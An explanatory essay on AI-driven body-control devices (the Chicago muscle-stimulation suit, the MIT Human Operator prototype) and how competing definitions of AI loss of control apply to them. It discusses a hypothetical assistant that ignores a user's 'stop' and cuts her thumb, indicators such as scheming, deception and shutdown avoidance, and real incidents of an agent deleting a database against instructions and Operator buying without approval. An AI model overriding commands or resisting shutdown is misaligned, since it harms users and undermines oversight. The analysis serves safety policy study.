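# AI systems that control a user's body: are they a distinct loss-of-control risk?

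## Machines that move or steer a person's body

A body-coupled system is an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose output directly moves, restrains or stimulates its user's body. It might send current into a forearm so that the fingers close, drive a wearable robot that swings the leg forward, or stimulate the brain through electrodes. Software-only systems, such as chatbots and software agents, affect people through text, sound, images and actions on computers, and users make any resulting movements themselves.

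Therapists have used electrical stimulation to move stroke patients' muscles for several decades, and researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, have published about 150 works on muscle stimulation. In most of that work, a programmer fixed the movements in advance. In 2026, a group at the University of Chicago and a student team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) each connected a general-purpose AI model to a muscle stimulator. In both systems, the model chose the movement based on a camera image and a spoken request.

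Such a system could in principle override its user, meaning it could produce or block a movement or choice against that person's decision or without one. In AI policy, "loss of control" usually means that human oversight fails to constrain an AI system. Whether an override counts as loss of control, or is closer to the hazard of a badly guarded machine tool, depends first on what the devices physically do.

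### How the devices act on the body

Electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) sends current through electrodes on the skin. *Physiological Basis of Skeletal Muscle Electrical Stimulation in Heart Failure* (Sendrowski and Kozłowski, 2026) explains that at clinical strengths the current activates branches of motor nerves near the electrodes, which make the muscle contract, rather than activating the muscle directly. Below a certain strength, called the motor threshold, only sensory nerves respond, so the person feels something but does not move. Above it, the muscle contracts without voluntary effort. A smooth contraction commonly requires 20 to 50 pulses a second, according to *A Compositional Calibration Framework for Multi-Channel Functional Electrical Stimulation*. EMS can produce only as much force as the wearer's own muscles can, and only in the muscles that the current reaches.

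An exoskeleton is a worn robot that pushes on the limbs from outside or holds them still. The force comes from the machine, so it can exceed what the wearer could manage alone. *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* (Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues, 2026) mentions exoskeletons that help patients walk after surgery and adjust how much of the work they do during use. It also lists devices that help warehouse workers lift, soldiers carry heavy loads and film crews hold up a camera.

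Brain stimulation acts before any muscle does. Some methods work from outside the skull. Transcranial alternating current stimulation, for example, passes a weak current through the scalp, and Mueller and colleagues note that research has only begun to show how it might control mental functions. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) uses electrodes implanted deep in the brain, and an "adaptive" version adjusts itself to the brain signals it records. A related technique, galvanic vestibular stimulation, sends current to the balance organs of the inner ear. Game designers have used it to give players a pleasant vertigo. A person who suddenly feels off balance leans or steps to correct it, so this technique can steer someone without directly contracting their muscles.

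A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads brain signals, stimulates the brain, or does both. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) describes one that only reads. Electrodes on the scalp pick up signs that a user may be dissatisfied with a language model's answer, and the model then revises the answer once more. The output appears on a screen, as with any other chatbot.

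Devices that read a person's movements are easy to confuse with devices that drive them because the hardware looks alike. *MIT researchers channel AI to turn hand gestures into robot training data* (Ngowi, 2026) describes an ultrasound wristband from MIT that images the muscles and tendons under the skin. An AI model turns the images into the positions of the hand's 22 degrees of freedom, the separate ways its joints can bend or rotate, and a robot hand copies the gesture. With eight volunteers, the wristband mirrored hand shapes, including all 26 letters of American Sign Language, within 120 milliseconds. It has no means of moving the wearer's own hand, unlike an electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) cuff worn on the same forearm.

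Some devices both read signals from the body and move it. *Intention-driven functional electrical stimulation therapy using a wearable high-density electrode sleeve* describes a sleeve for people recovering from a stroke. The sleeve uses electromyography (EMG), which measures the electrical activity of muscles, to detect which movement the patient is attempting, and then stimulates the arm to assist it. The patient therefore still starts each movement, at least as long as the sleeve detects the attempt correctly.

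### From a nudge to a movement nobody can resist

Devices vary widely in how much control they leave to the user. Mueller and colleagues, who brought 24 researchers together for a five-day seminar on the problems of computers that take control of bodies, describe a range. At one end, a vibration or slight pull suggests a movement, and the person decides whether to carry it out. At the other, the device generates the movement or overrides the person's own, which makes it difficult or impossible to resist in the moment. They add that the user's awareness can vary separately from the force. A computer may control a person's body without the person noticing, or the person may notice and push back.

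People in the field drew up this list from experience and did not measure how many devices fall at the forceful end. The organisers invited people whom they knew or could find online, and they concede that the group could have included more participants with a less "positive mindset". Still, builders of these devices have good reason to describe them as gentle, which makes their inclusion of irresistible movement more credible.

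People also give up control of their bodies willingly, for reasons that the seminar's participants sorted into six groups. One is to do something they otherwise couldn't. An EMS system can guide a person's hand to draw the flow of air around a model car even if the person knows no aerodynamics, though Mueller and colleagues warn that performing better with the device may not leave the user with any skill. Another reason is to act faster than humanly possible, as when a stimulator makes someone press a camera's shutter before they could have reacted. Patients accept control to recover an ability lost to injury or disease, ideally from a device that they can later take off. Others want to save effort, for instance by letting the machine control one hand while they attend to something else. People also give up control for entertainment, as passengers have long done on roller coasters.

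The remaining reason is to lose an ability on purpose. A worker might want a device that stops an arm from reaching into dangerous machinery. A person with a compulsive habit might ask a machine to block the gesture. These cases differ from the rest because the machine has to oppose what the user is trying to do at that moment. Someone who asks on Monday for a machine to keep his hand away from the bottle on Friday has consented to the restraint, but he may be furious about it when Friday comes. Mueller and colleagues also point out that users can be less than fully willing. Employers might press staff to wear a device so that they can work longer, and a machine that restrains its wearer for his own good could also be used to restrain an offender for the benefit of others.

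### A suit that composes its own movements

Ho, Nith and colleagues (2026) built the Chicago system and presented it in *Generative Muscle Stimulation*, which won a Best Paper Award at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They were responding to the rigidity of earlier EMS. Affordance++, a system from 2015, could make a user shake a can of spray paint before painting, but it held instructions for only six objects. It could not distinguish the spray paint from a can of cooking oil, which needs no shaking.

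In the new system the user wears a Teslasuit, a commercial garment with motion sensors and 80 stimulation channels, and smart glasses with a camera and a microphone. In one example from the paper, a traveller in Germany is in front of a tilt-turn window, which opens at the top when the handle is turned all the way up. She says, "EMS, help me open this window for ventilation." The software transcribes the request and adds a photograph from the glasses, her location, the position of her hands and the objects it recognises.

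All this goes to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text and that newer models have since overtaken. The model first writes a short tutorial on opening the window. A second call to the model turns the tutorial into bodily movements, using a text description of her current limb positions. A third call matches each movement to one of a fixed list of muscle contractions that the electrodes can produce. The last step matters because a language model does not otherwise produce commands that a stimulator can execute.

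The instructions then go through a filter that contains no AI model. It uses a table of human joint limits to cancel any instruction that a body cannot carry out, such as turning the neck by 180 degrees, or by ten degrees when the neck has already turned as far as it goes. If a joint can make only part of the movement, the filter assigns the rest to the next joint towards the torso, so a 45-degree turn of the wrist becomes 14 degrees at the wrist and 31 at the elbow. The filter checks only whether the body can make a movement, so it would allow a turn of the wrist that is well within range but tips over a pan of hot oil.

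Before moving the user, the system reads out a summary ("I will move fingers and arm") and waits for her to say "EMS, continue". The current then closes her fingers on the handle, moves her wrist and shoulder to turn it upwards, and bends her elbow to pull the window open. Throughout, the software uses simple rules to compare each joint's actual movement with the expected one. If a joint has not moved for three seconds, the stimulation stops. If it moves the opposite way, the software treats this as a refusal and ends the interaction. After each movement, the glasses take another photograph and the model picks the next step, which may repeat the previous one up to five times.

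In another example, the system failed at first to open a child-proof pill bottle because it made the user squeeze the cap and turn it. She told it that the bottle had not opened and asked for something different, and its next attempt, pushing and turning the cap, worked.

A user can end the movement by saying "EMS stop" or "EMS pause", or by pushing against the stimulation. The software listens for commands in a separate process, which stays available while the rest is busy. Users can also lower the strength from "actuate", the maximum they agreed to during calibration, to "nudge" or to "tactile", which they can feel but which doesn't move them. Ho and colleagues argue that these arrangements preserve the user's autonomy even though the movements are involuntary. That seems fair for the system they describe, but the spoken command and the push both depend on the suit's own microphone, sensors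 and software.

In this version, the whole chain is too slow to help someone catch a falling glass. Generating a set of instructions took 23.6 seconds on average, compared with 7.2 seconds for a single call to the model. The researchers chose examples in which a wait does no harm.

### What happens when the instructions are wrong

Ho and colleagues ran an ablation study, removing one component of the system at a time to see how much worse the output got. They tested 12 tasks, including using a mitre saw, taking the stone out of an avocado and getting a cycling shoe out of its pedal. Three of the researchers, with a combined 23 years of experience in electrical muscle stimulation (EMS), wrote the best sequence of stimulations for each task by hand. Each generated sequence received penalty points for the edits needed to turn it into the handwritten one, so lower scores were better. A missing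 instruction added 6 points and a superfluous one added 1. Using the wrong side of the body, using the wrong joint, or moving a joint beyond its limit added 2 points each.

| Version of the system | Distance with these costs | Distance without weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 15.4 | 10 |
| Without the user's pose | 24.6 | 11 |
| Without context (photograph, location, specific request) | 28.4 | 12 |
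| Without joint limits and related knowledge of the body | 30.8 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 with only a list of valid movements | 45.6 | 19 |

The paper summarises this as about three times fewer errors than the bare model, the ratio of 45.6 to 15.4. Much of that improvement depends on how the errors were weighted. Without the weights, the reduction is a little under half (from 19 to 10). On the four tasks chosen because body position mattered, the full system was further from the experts' answer (11) than the versions without context or without pose (9 each). The people who built the system also wrote the reference answers and set the weights. A person can usually complete a task through several different sequences of movements, so distance from one expert sequence is a rough guide to whether a task such as opening the window would succeed.

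The case for the joint limits still holds. The handle of the tilt-turn window has to turn half a circle, and the language model proposed rotating the wrist by 180 degrees, which no wrist can do. The version without joint limits passed this instruction on, while the full system spread the turn over the elbow and shoulder. Even so, the full system's output never perfectly matched the experts' sequences, and the second study used its typical mistakes as material.

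In that study 12 people, with an average age of 25, each attempted six tasks while electrodes moved their arms, hands or neck. For the window they received correct instructions. In the other five tasks the first set contained a deliberate error:

- with the pill bottle, the stimulation turned the cap without pushing it down;
- with a magnetic sweeper for picking up nails, it pulled the release lever before there was anything to release;
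- with a disposable camera, it added movements that had nothing to do with taking a picture;
- with the avocado tool, it turned the neck where it should have turned the hand;
- with the spray can, it shook the empty left hand while the can was in the right.

Participants thought aloud and could ask the system to repeat, slow down or think again. Asking it to think again produced the correct version. Instead of running the system live, an experimenter listened and triggered sequences the software had generated earlier, which removed the wait and any mishearing. The researchers also switched off the spoken announcement, so that participants had only the movement to go by, and set the strength to "actuate".

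Participants reached the goal in 92 percent of the 72 trials, and in 90 percent of those with faulty instructions. All 12 opened the window. Of the six failures, one was a person who never got the pill bottle open, and five were people who painted successfully without realising that they should have shaken the can. In about 28 percent of the faulty trials participants worked around the error themselves, and in about 65 percent they asked the system to think again. One noticed that the shaking was in the wrong hand and did it with the other. Some complained only after the movement had achieved nothing, while others objected at the first odd gesture. One participant remarked that the "body's intuitions help notice errors right away", which written instructions do not offer.

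That is encouraging, but four participants gave meaning to movements that had none. One thought the pointless elbow movements in the camera task were meant to help with looking through the viewfinder, and another thought they might be for "checking something". People who expect a machine to be helpful apparently invent reasons for what it does, and experiments on the sense of agency, the feeling that "I did this", bear on how far that can go. The conditions were also easy, because the errors were harmless, the participants were there to judge the instructions, and no task required them to fight off a movement. The results are good evidence that people can correct a mistaken plan when they have time and a working voice command, but they are little evidence of how people would handle a strong movement that arrives without warning.

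### A language model on three fingers

Human Operator, a prototype from MIT, does a similar thing with far less machinery. A student team built it at MIT Media Lab's *HARD MODE* (2026), a 48-hour hackathon in March for devices that combine hardware and AI, and won the prize for learning tools. The team's site, Human Operator's *We gave AI a body*, advertises a tool that lets AI "briefly take control of your body" so that the user can learn or do things they otherwise could not.

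The user speaks a request, and a head-mounted camera captures the scene. Both go to Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, which chooses a hand movement. A small circuit board then opens and closes relays that switch the current to the electrodes. According to the instructions for Human Operator's published code, the relays control the little, middle and index fingers, and the phrase "Hey Operator" activates the commands. Min's *What if AI could move your hand?* reports demonstrations in which the hand waves, plays a few notes on a piano and makes an "OK" sign.

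The movements are unimpressive, but the team needed only two days, a commercial model that anyone can pay to use by the call, gel electrodes and hobby electronics. The Chicago group had placed a joint-limit filter, a spoken announcement and a confirmation step between the model's output and the muscle stimulation. The instructions for Human Operator describe none of these safeguards, nor a spoken command to stop. In one extra demonstration, a ball in the camera picture triggers an avoidance movement without a request, whereas playing a piano tune requires one. With only three fingers and brief pulses involved, this is hardly alarming, and it would be unfair to judge a weekend project by the standards of a medical device. But the project does show that other builders can leave out the Chicago suit's safeguards.

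### What the devices cannot yet do

Both systems are weak. In the Chicago study, the current often didn't produce enough force to open the pill bottle, and participants finished opening it with their own strength. They also aimed the movements themselves, because the stimulation can bend a wrist but cannot place a magnet over a nail. The human hand has more than 30 muscles, many of them small or deep, and surface electrodes mainly reach those close to the skin. Ho and colleagues state that nobody has yet shown that EMS can produce many of the complex movements that everyday manual skills require.

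A user also cannot sustain stimulated movement for long, because the muscle tires quickly. In a voluntary effort, the nervous system rotates the work among groups of muscle fibres, but stimulation activates the same groups in every contraction, as Sendrowski and Kozłowski explain. Researchers have tried varying the pulses and spreading them over several electrodes, but *Electrical stimulation in upper limb assistance* reports no generally accepted remedy, and an assistive device would have to work reliably for hours.

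Someone also has to fit the device to each wearer, because the same current produces different contractions in people with different amounts of muscle and fat. This means placing the electrodes and calibrating the strength of the current, sometimes again during use as the state of the body changes. In University of Chicago's *When AI Meets Muscle*, Pedro Lopes, who supervised the Chicago work, says the system is not something to wear in everyday life and calls it a "superhero suit" for the laboratory. New Atlas' *AI suit teaches you new skills by taking control of your muscles* found no commercial timeline for it.

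Exoskeletons can apply more force than EMS, but they are bulkier. Mueller and colleagues observe that stronger actuators tend to be heavier, stiffer and hotter, which tires the wearer and can get in the way of ordinary movement. Many designs assume a standard gait and two limbs of equal strength, so they fit other people badly. Some wearers need help putting the exoskeleton on and taking it off, even though it is meant to make them more independent.

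These limits come from particular hardware, and some have known workarounds. Twenty years ago the first interactive EMS system moved only the biceps; later ones move single fingers, the head and the feet. *Epineural stimulation on distal brachial plexus for functional restoration* notes, discussing work on primates, that electrodes under the skin can target individual muscles better than electrodes on the skin. But the wearer then needs an operation and cannot take the device off at the end of the day.

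## What "loss of control" means, and whose control is meant

A person with electrodes under the skin, or in a suit that no longer responds to commands, has less control than before, but "loss of control" can refer to people's control of their own bodies, a user's control of a device, or society's control of AI systems. AI policy is mostly concerned with control of AI systems, whereas worries about muscle stimulators tend to start with the body or the device.

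A person can lose one of these kinds of control and keep the others. When the Chicago suit closes a traveller's fingers on a window handle, the current moves her hand, so she briefly gives up control of part of her body. She still controls the device, because she can say "EMS stop". If she instead turned the strength down too low to move her, and the software then ignored everything she said, she would lose control of the device but keep control of her hand. Society keeps control in both cases, since the manufacturer can change the software and a bystander can help her out of the suit. Society could also lose control of an AI system while people kept control of their bodies, for example if the system copied itself onto computers where nobody could delete it.

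An argument about body-coupled systems fails if it moves between these meanings without saying so. For example:

1. An AI system that closes a user's hand against her will takes control away from her.
2. Losing control to AI could be catastrophic for humanity.
3. Therefore, an AI system that closes a user's hand against her will could be catastrophic for humanity.

The conclusion needs a further premise to connect a woman's control of her hand (statement 1) with humanity's control of its AI systems (statement 2). Perhaps a single model drives millions of such devices, or the people who would have to shut down a dangerous AI system are wearing them. Either might be true, but someone would have to show it. The same ambiguity can hide a real problem. A manufacturer could say, correctly, that its glove will never escape human oversight, and conclude that it poses no control problem, even though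 a user might be unable to open her hand.

### A hand that closes after "stop"

A hypothetical case makes the definitions easier to compare. A woman wears a muscle stimulator on her forearm, controlled by an assistant that uses a general-purpose AI model. She asks it to help her use a pair of garden shears. As the assistant begins to close her hand, she notices that the thumb of her other hand is between the blades and says "stop". The current continues and the shears cut her thumb. A few seconds later she pulls off the electrodes. The cause could be a device fault, an attacker or a misaligned aim, and under some definitions the cause affects whether this counts as loss of control.

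### Definitions that ask whether anyone can regain control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, uses the term "loss of control" for cases that meet two conditions: nobody controls the general-purpose AI system or systems involved, and people could get control back only at extreme cost or not at all.

The assistant is a general-purpose AI system, but it meets neither condition. For a few seconds the user could not control it, but her neighbour could have switched it off and the manufacturer could withdraw it. She regained control just by peeling off some electrodes. If she had an implant that only a surgeon could remove, regaining control might be extremely costly for her, but someone else could still control the system.

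The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the wording "no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the same phrase and adds that a scenario can involve one system or many and can start by accident or on purpose. A single malfunctioning assistant therefore fails to qualify because the electrodes are easy to take off, not because the case is too small or accidental.

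Both documents also recognise "passive" loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to oversee. "Passive" describes how people lose control, and losing it this way does not make it any harder to regain. A muscle stimulator can look like an example because the wearer has handed over a movement that may be too fast for her to check, but the woman with the shears still has a clear path to regaining control, even if she does so too late to prevent the injury to her thumb.

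Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, look at control from the developer's side. They draw on four types of control that Yampolskiy distinguished in 2020:

- under explicit control, a system follows direct orders;
- under implicit control, it uses common sense to interpret them;
- under intention-based control, it works out what people probably want and does that;
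- under delegated control, it acts on what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for a command.

Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as a failure of implicit or intention-based control, so that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. They leave out explicit control because a system that takes every order literally can behave unsafely. The shears case seems to fall outside their definition because "stop" is a direct order. An assistant that ignores "stop" arguably also fails at intention-based control, since it doesn't do what its user plainly wants, but the definition also requires that developers lose the ability to predict or steer it. If the developer had programmed the assistant to finish every grip it starts, because a half-closed hand drops things, the developer could still predict and steer the assistant while it cut the user's thumb.

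### Definitions that ask whether people can direct the system

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI uses a broader definition, with no condition about cost or permanence. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the Code as addressing risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this covers the woman with the shears, who could neither direct the assistant nor shut it down when she needed to.

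The Code's wording does, however, refer to a model. If the model sent the command to stop but a relay stuck, people would have lost control of a switch while still controlling the model. The user's thumb would be cut either way, but the wording covers only an override that began in the model.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised constraints that the human operator is "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert" outcomes that nobody wanted. If the wearer counts as the operator, this description closely fits the case of the shears. Her "stop" was a constraint, the assistant departed from it, and she could neither prevent the cut nor undo it.

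To track the risk, they propose seven indicators, which are behaviours that could signal progress towards loss of control:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned;
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of the people who run the system;
- deception;
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown or correction;
- acquiring resources without authorisation;
- goal misgeneralisation, or competently pursuing a goal that gave the right results in training but is not the intended one;
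- drift, a gradual loss of alignment while the system is in use.

Whether the shears case shows any of these depends on the cause. If a relay stuck, it shows none of them. If the assistant carried on because it had learned to value completed grips, that would be goal misgeneralisation. If it ignored "stop" to avoid interruption, that would look like self-preserving behaviour. Assuming one indicator is present, the report's six warning levels would apply roughly as follows.

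| Level | Signs, in shortened form | A matching version of the case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere | The assistant stops when told |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests | It ignores "stop" in a laboratory trial |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in use, or several research findings that agree | One customer cuts her thumb |
| 3 | Multiple incidents with a consistent pattern | Users of several products report the same override |
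| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators together, concealment, measurable harm | Assistants override many users and hide it |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale | Nobody can switch the assistants off, and injuries mount |

A single injury in ordinary use would therefore be level 2. A cut thumb is also measurable harm, which appears at level 4, but level 4 also lists widespread incidents and strategic concealment. The level depends on how far the warning signs have spread, so the severity of one person's injury makes little difference.

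The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from September 2025, has a broader list. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise it, the list includes AI systems that behave contrary to human instruction, alter safety constraints without authorisation or subvert shutdown mechanisms. The first item would cover the shears. But the list ends with systems that "otherwise" behave unpredictably in ways harmful to humanity, and "otherwise" suggests that the earlier items must harm humanity too. If so, the bill's list would not cover a system that harmed only one person's thumb.

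An AI system that controls a user's body easily counts as a loss of control under the loosest usage of the term. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called loss of control "poorly defined to date", and the paper says that a chatbot getting round one of its guardrails is technically a loss-of-control event.

### Apollo Research's three degrees

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tries to organise these definitions by looking at the scenarios people have in mind. It reviews 130 works and identifies 40 scenarios that could fit at least one of four official or expert definitions. It keeps the 12 whose outcomes were specific enough to estimate an economic cost.

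They graded each scenario by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from causing further harm, and to interrupt the harm already under way. This gave them three degrees:

- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control covers events that cause great damage or suffering and are difficult, though possible, to contain.
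- Strict loss of control covers events of maximum severity that are permanent, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in losses. This is an inflation-adjusted threshold from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of $1 billion or more. Eight of their 12 scenarios fell in the bounded category and four in the strict category.

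The shears are a clear case of deviation. The researchers plotted costs on a logarithmic scale on which $550 trillion scores 100, using the formula

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

If the cut costs $10,000 to treat, it scores 27, and the $1.4 billion boundary scores 62. Reaching the boundary would take 140,000 such injuries.

Stix and colleagues do not regard deviation as loss of control. They acknowledge the EU Code could literally include it, but think its drafters did not intend this. The Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, meaning one that can have a significant impact on the EU market and spread at scale. They apply the same reasoning to two real incidents. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's database against instructions. In the other, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Operator's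 purchase is much like the shears case, since in both an assistant takes an action its user had not approved.

Their argument about the Code is persuasive. Their argument from the literature, where every concrete scenario they found lay above the boundary, is weaker. They selected works that discuss the implications of future AI progress, and such works have little reason to discuss harms as minor as a cut thumb. The scenarios show how that literature uses the term "loss of control", but not whether the term should also cover smaller losses.

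The cost scale also works badly for one kind of body-coupled case. Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for both axes because persistence was hard to price separately. If someone has an implanted stimulator that nobody can safely remove and that overrides her every day for the rest of her life, the harm is as persistent as it could be for her, but the cost of one person's injury would put it near the bottom of both axes. Stix and colleagues accept that money may not be the ideal measure, and mention an alternative that scores the effect on each person's health from 0 to 1. That would record how much she had lost, although the total would still be small.

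### Control as setting goals and achieving them

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that people who write about losing control seldom explain what control is. Many sources, including RAND, a US research organisation, treat it as human oversight of the AI system. Chin and colleagues instead define people as being in control when they can "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does.

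They call whoever sets the goals an "entity", which can be a person, a company or a looser group, and whatever the entity uses to achieve them a "system". The two can overlap. That suits a muscle stimulator, which works through the user's own arm. An entity in control has to meet four requirements, and the woman with the shears has trouble with all of them:

- She must be able to set and reset goals. She changed her own goal when she saw her thumb, but could not change the one the assistant was working towards.
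- She needs a working control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. She saw the danger and decided to stop, but her intervention, the spoken command, had no effect.
- She needs "requisite variety", which means enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. If the current closed her hand more strongly or more quickly than she could open it, she did not have that capacity.
- The goals of the system's parts must be sufficiently aligned with hers. The assistant was part of what she was using to prune a hedge, and it worked against her.

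The case therefore counts as an individual's loss of control over a low-level goal. Chin and colleagues hold that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. The woman lost control of a grip but kept control of what she did with the rest of her afternoon. They also treat control as relative to a particular person or group, so the manufacturer can be in control of the assistant while its user is not. The argument about the hand and humanity fails because it changes both whose control is at stake and the level at which they lose it.

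One failure does not necessarily mean that someone has lost control, because the definition concerns what a person can reliably achieve. Chin and colleagues let the context determine how reliable control must be, and mention equipment that has to work 95 percent of the time. A stop command that failed one time in 20 would be tolerable on a music player but not on garden shears.

A person can also lose control without the AI system gaining it. A stuck relay counts as a cause just as a misaligned aim does. Chin and colleagues' other examples include an airline chatbot that offered discounts against company policy and research journals swamped with fake submissions, and they say that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time. By the same reasoning, a woman whose ordinary shears jammed would have lost some control too. The definition is therefore useful for identifying what the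 assistant took from its user, but not for showing that an AI system adds a new kind of risk.

### What these analyses say about bodies

None of these definitions mentions the human body, and the longer texts add little. The Institute for Security and Technology's report does not discuss implants, wearables or exoskeletons. It mentions medical devices once, listing them with aviation and nuclear power as fields where complex systems have behaved in ways their operators could not correct in time. It also describes a hypothetical AI system connecting itself without authorisation to the "Internet of Things", the network of physical objects with sensors and software. That network would include a connected muscle stimulator, though the report doesn't mention this.

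Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cover only general-purpose AI, mainly language models and the agents built on them. The Chicago suit and Human Operator would fall within that scope because both send requests to such a model, but an exoskeleton that runs a fixed walking program would not.

The chapter of Apollo's *Playbook* that sets out the three degrees doesn't mention implants, wearables or exoskeletons either, but it surveys how other industries use "loss of control". For car safety regulators, the phrase can mean that a vehicle rotates away from the path its driver intended. In aviation, it can mean that a remote pilot cannot command an unmanned aircraft. These meanings are much closer to the shears than the AI definitions are, since each involves one operator and a machine that does not respond. Stix and colleagues found such meanings of limited use for AI, because other sectors have not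 yet had to consider a system that might itself drive the loss of control.

A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate covers the active and passive routes to loss of control but does not mention implants, wearables or bodies. It cites UK government guidance to regulators that people must be able to intervene in an AI system's operations and potentially interrupt them, however safe or autonomous the system is. An assistant that ignores "stop" would not meet that standard.

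The most relevant passage in the 2026 Safety Report is about "risks to human autonomy", which Bengio and colleagues class as a systemic risk. They treat loss of control separately, as a malfunction. They take autonomy to include "agency", which they define as the opportunity, ability and freedom to enact one's choices. The woman with the shears lost agency in this sense. But the topics they list under autonomy are declining cognitive skills, excessive trust in automated advice, emotional dependence and information environments shaped by AI. All of these affect what people think, feel or know, and none involves a machine moving someone's limbs.

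Uuk and colleagues' list of properties that contribute to loss of control has a similar emphasis. It consists of agency (here the AI system's own), autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception. Persuasion and deception both influence people through what they believe.

Several AI companies' safety policies also include loss of control, or something close to it. According to Chin and colleagues, Meta's policy covers failures in the company's ability to understand and oversee its systems, and xAI measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy. NAVER, a South Korean company, reviews its models' capabilities after major performance improvements. Google DeepMind's framework, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, covers misaligned models that might interfere with an operator's ability to direct,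 modify or shut them down. In these accounts, the main concern is whether the people who build or run a model can control it. A company that sold its model to a muscle stimulator manufacturer could keep that control even if the person wearing the device had none.

### The case for a narrow definition, and for a broad one

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) defends the 2026 Safety Report's definition because it limits the term to catastrophic and existential risks, which need a different and more urgent response. Stix and colleagues worry that if every unwanted purchase counts as a loss of control, policymakers may come to regard the whole subject as exaggerated. Apollo Research's online summary of their report, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), adds that treating all degrees of loss of control alike could lead people to overreact to minor failures and prepare too little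 for serious ones. The woman with the shears needed a better off switch, and an emergency plan for an AI system that nobody can shut down would not have helped her.

A narrow definition also avoids overstating the evidence. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies, on systems available up to mid-2025, and concluded that they supported rating loss of control only as "weakly plausible". This rating means that the supporting evidence has serious limitations, not that loss of control is improbable. If small, well-documented failures also counted, loss of control would look firmly established, although the evidence for its catastrophic forms would be no better.

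The broad definition has the advantage of covering individuals. Someone whose implant overrides her every day has lost more control than most people ever will, but an analysis with a $1.4 billion threshold excludes her. Chin and colleagues argue that what people can no longer do matters more than what AI systems can do. They also cite Nyholm (2022), who points out that control over oneself is usually good, while control over others often is not. Control of one's own body is therefore worth protecting for its own sake, whereas society wants control of AI systems largely because of what they might otherwise do.

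Small failures can also give early warning of large ones. Stix and colleagues concede that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine", though they leave them out of their definition. If an assistant ignored "stop" because of a misaligned aim, that would be worth investigating even if it only ever bruised a finger, because the same model might be running other things. A stuck relay that caused the same failure would not give this warning.

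The narrow definition is better for emergency planning and for laws about the most capable models, while the broad one is better for deciding whether a device is fit to wear. Both can be used as long as writers say whose control they mean. The woman with the shears suffered an override, and lost control of her hand and of a device. To call that loss of control in the policy sense, someone would have to show how the harm could spread far beyond her and why nobody could stop it.

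## Faults, attacks and misaligned aims as causes of an override

The woman with the shears would have the same cut thumb whether a relay had stuck, someone had broken into the device or the model had a misaligned aim. But preventing a repeat would take a better relay in the first case, better security in the second and a better-trained model in the third.

To show that any of these causes makes body-coupled systems a distinct risk, and not a familiar hazard in a new place, someone would have to show at least one of three things:

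- **A new way of failing:** the system goes wrong in a way that ordinary machines and software-only systems do not.
- **A different remedy:** the precautions that work for those machines and systems would not prevent the harm.
- **A different scale:** the harm reaches more people, or hurts them more badly.

A hazard can pass only one of the tests. If a company sold ten million stimulators with a bad relay, the number of injuries would be new, but any electrical engineer would recognise the failure and know how to fix it.

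### A fault that overrode two flight crews

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner shows how much harm an ordinary fault can do. Its flight software included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could lower the nose without a command from the pilots. Aerospace America explains that MCAS did this by swivelling the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, the software pushed the nose down, and pushed it down again after the pilots raised it.

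On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports the combined toll of 346, as well as the death of a diver who was recovering bodies from the sea.

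The pilots moved their own arms and fought to bring the nose up, but the software kept moving the stabiliser to push the nose down. This was still an override, even though nothing touched their bodies, because the software blocked what they had decided to do.

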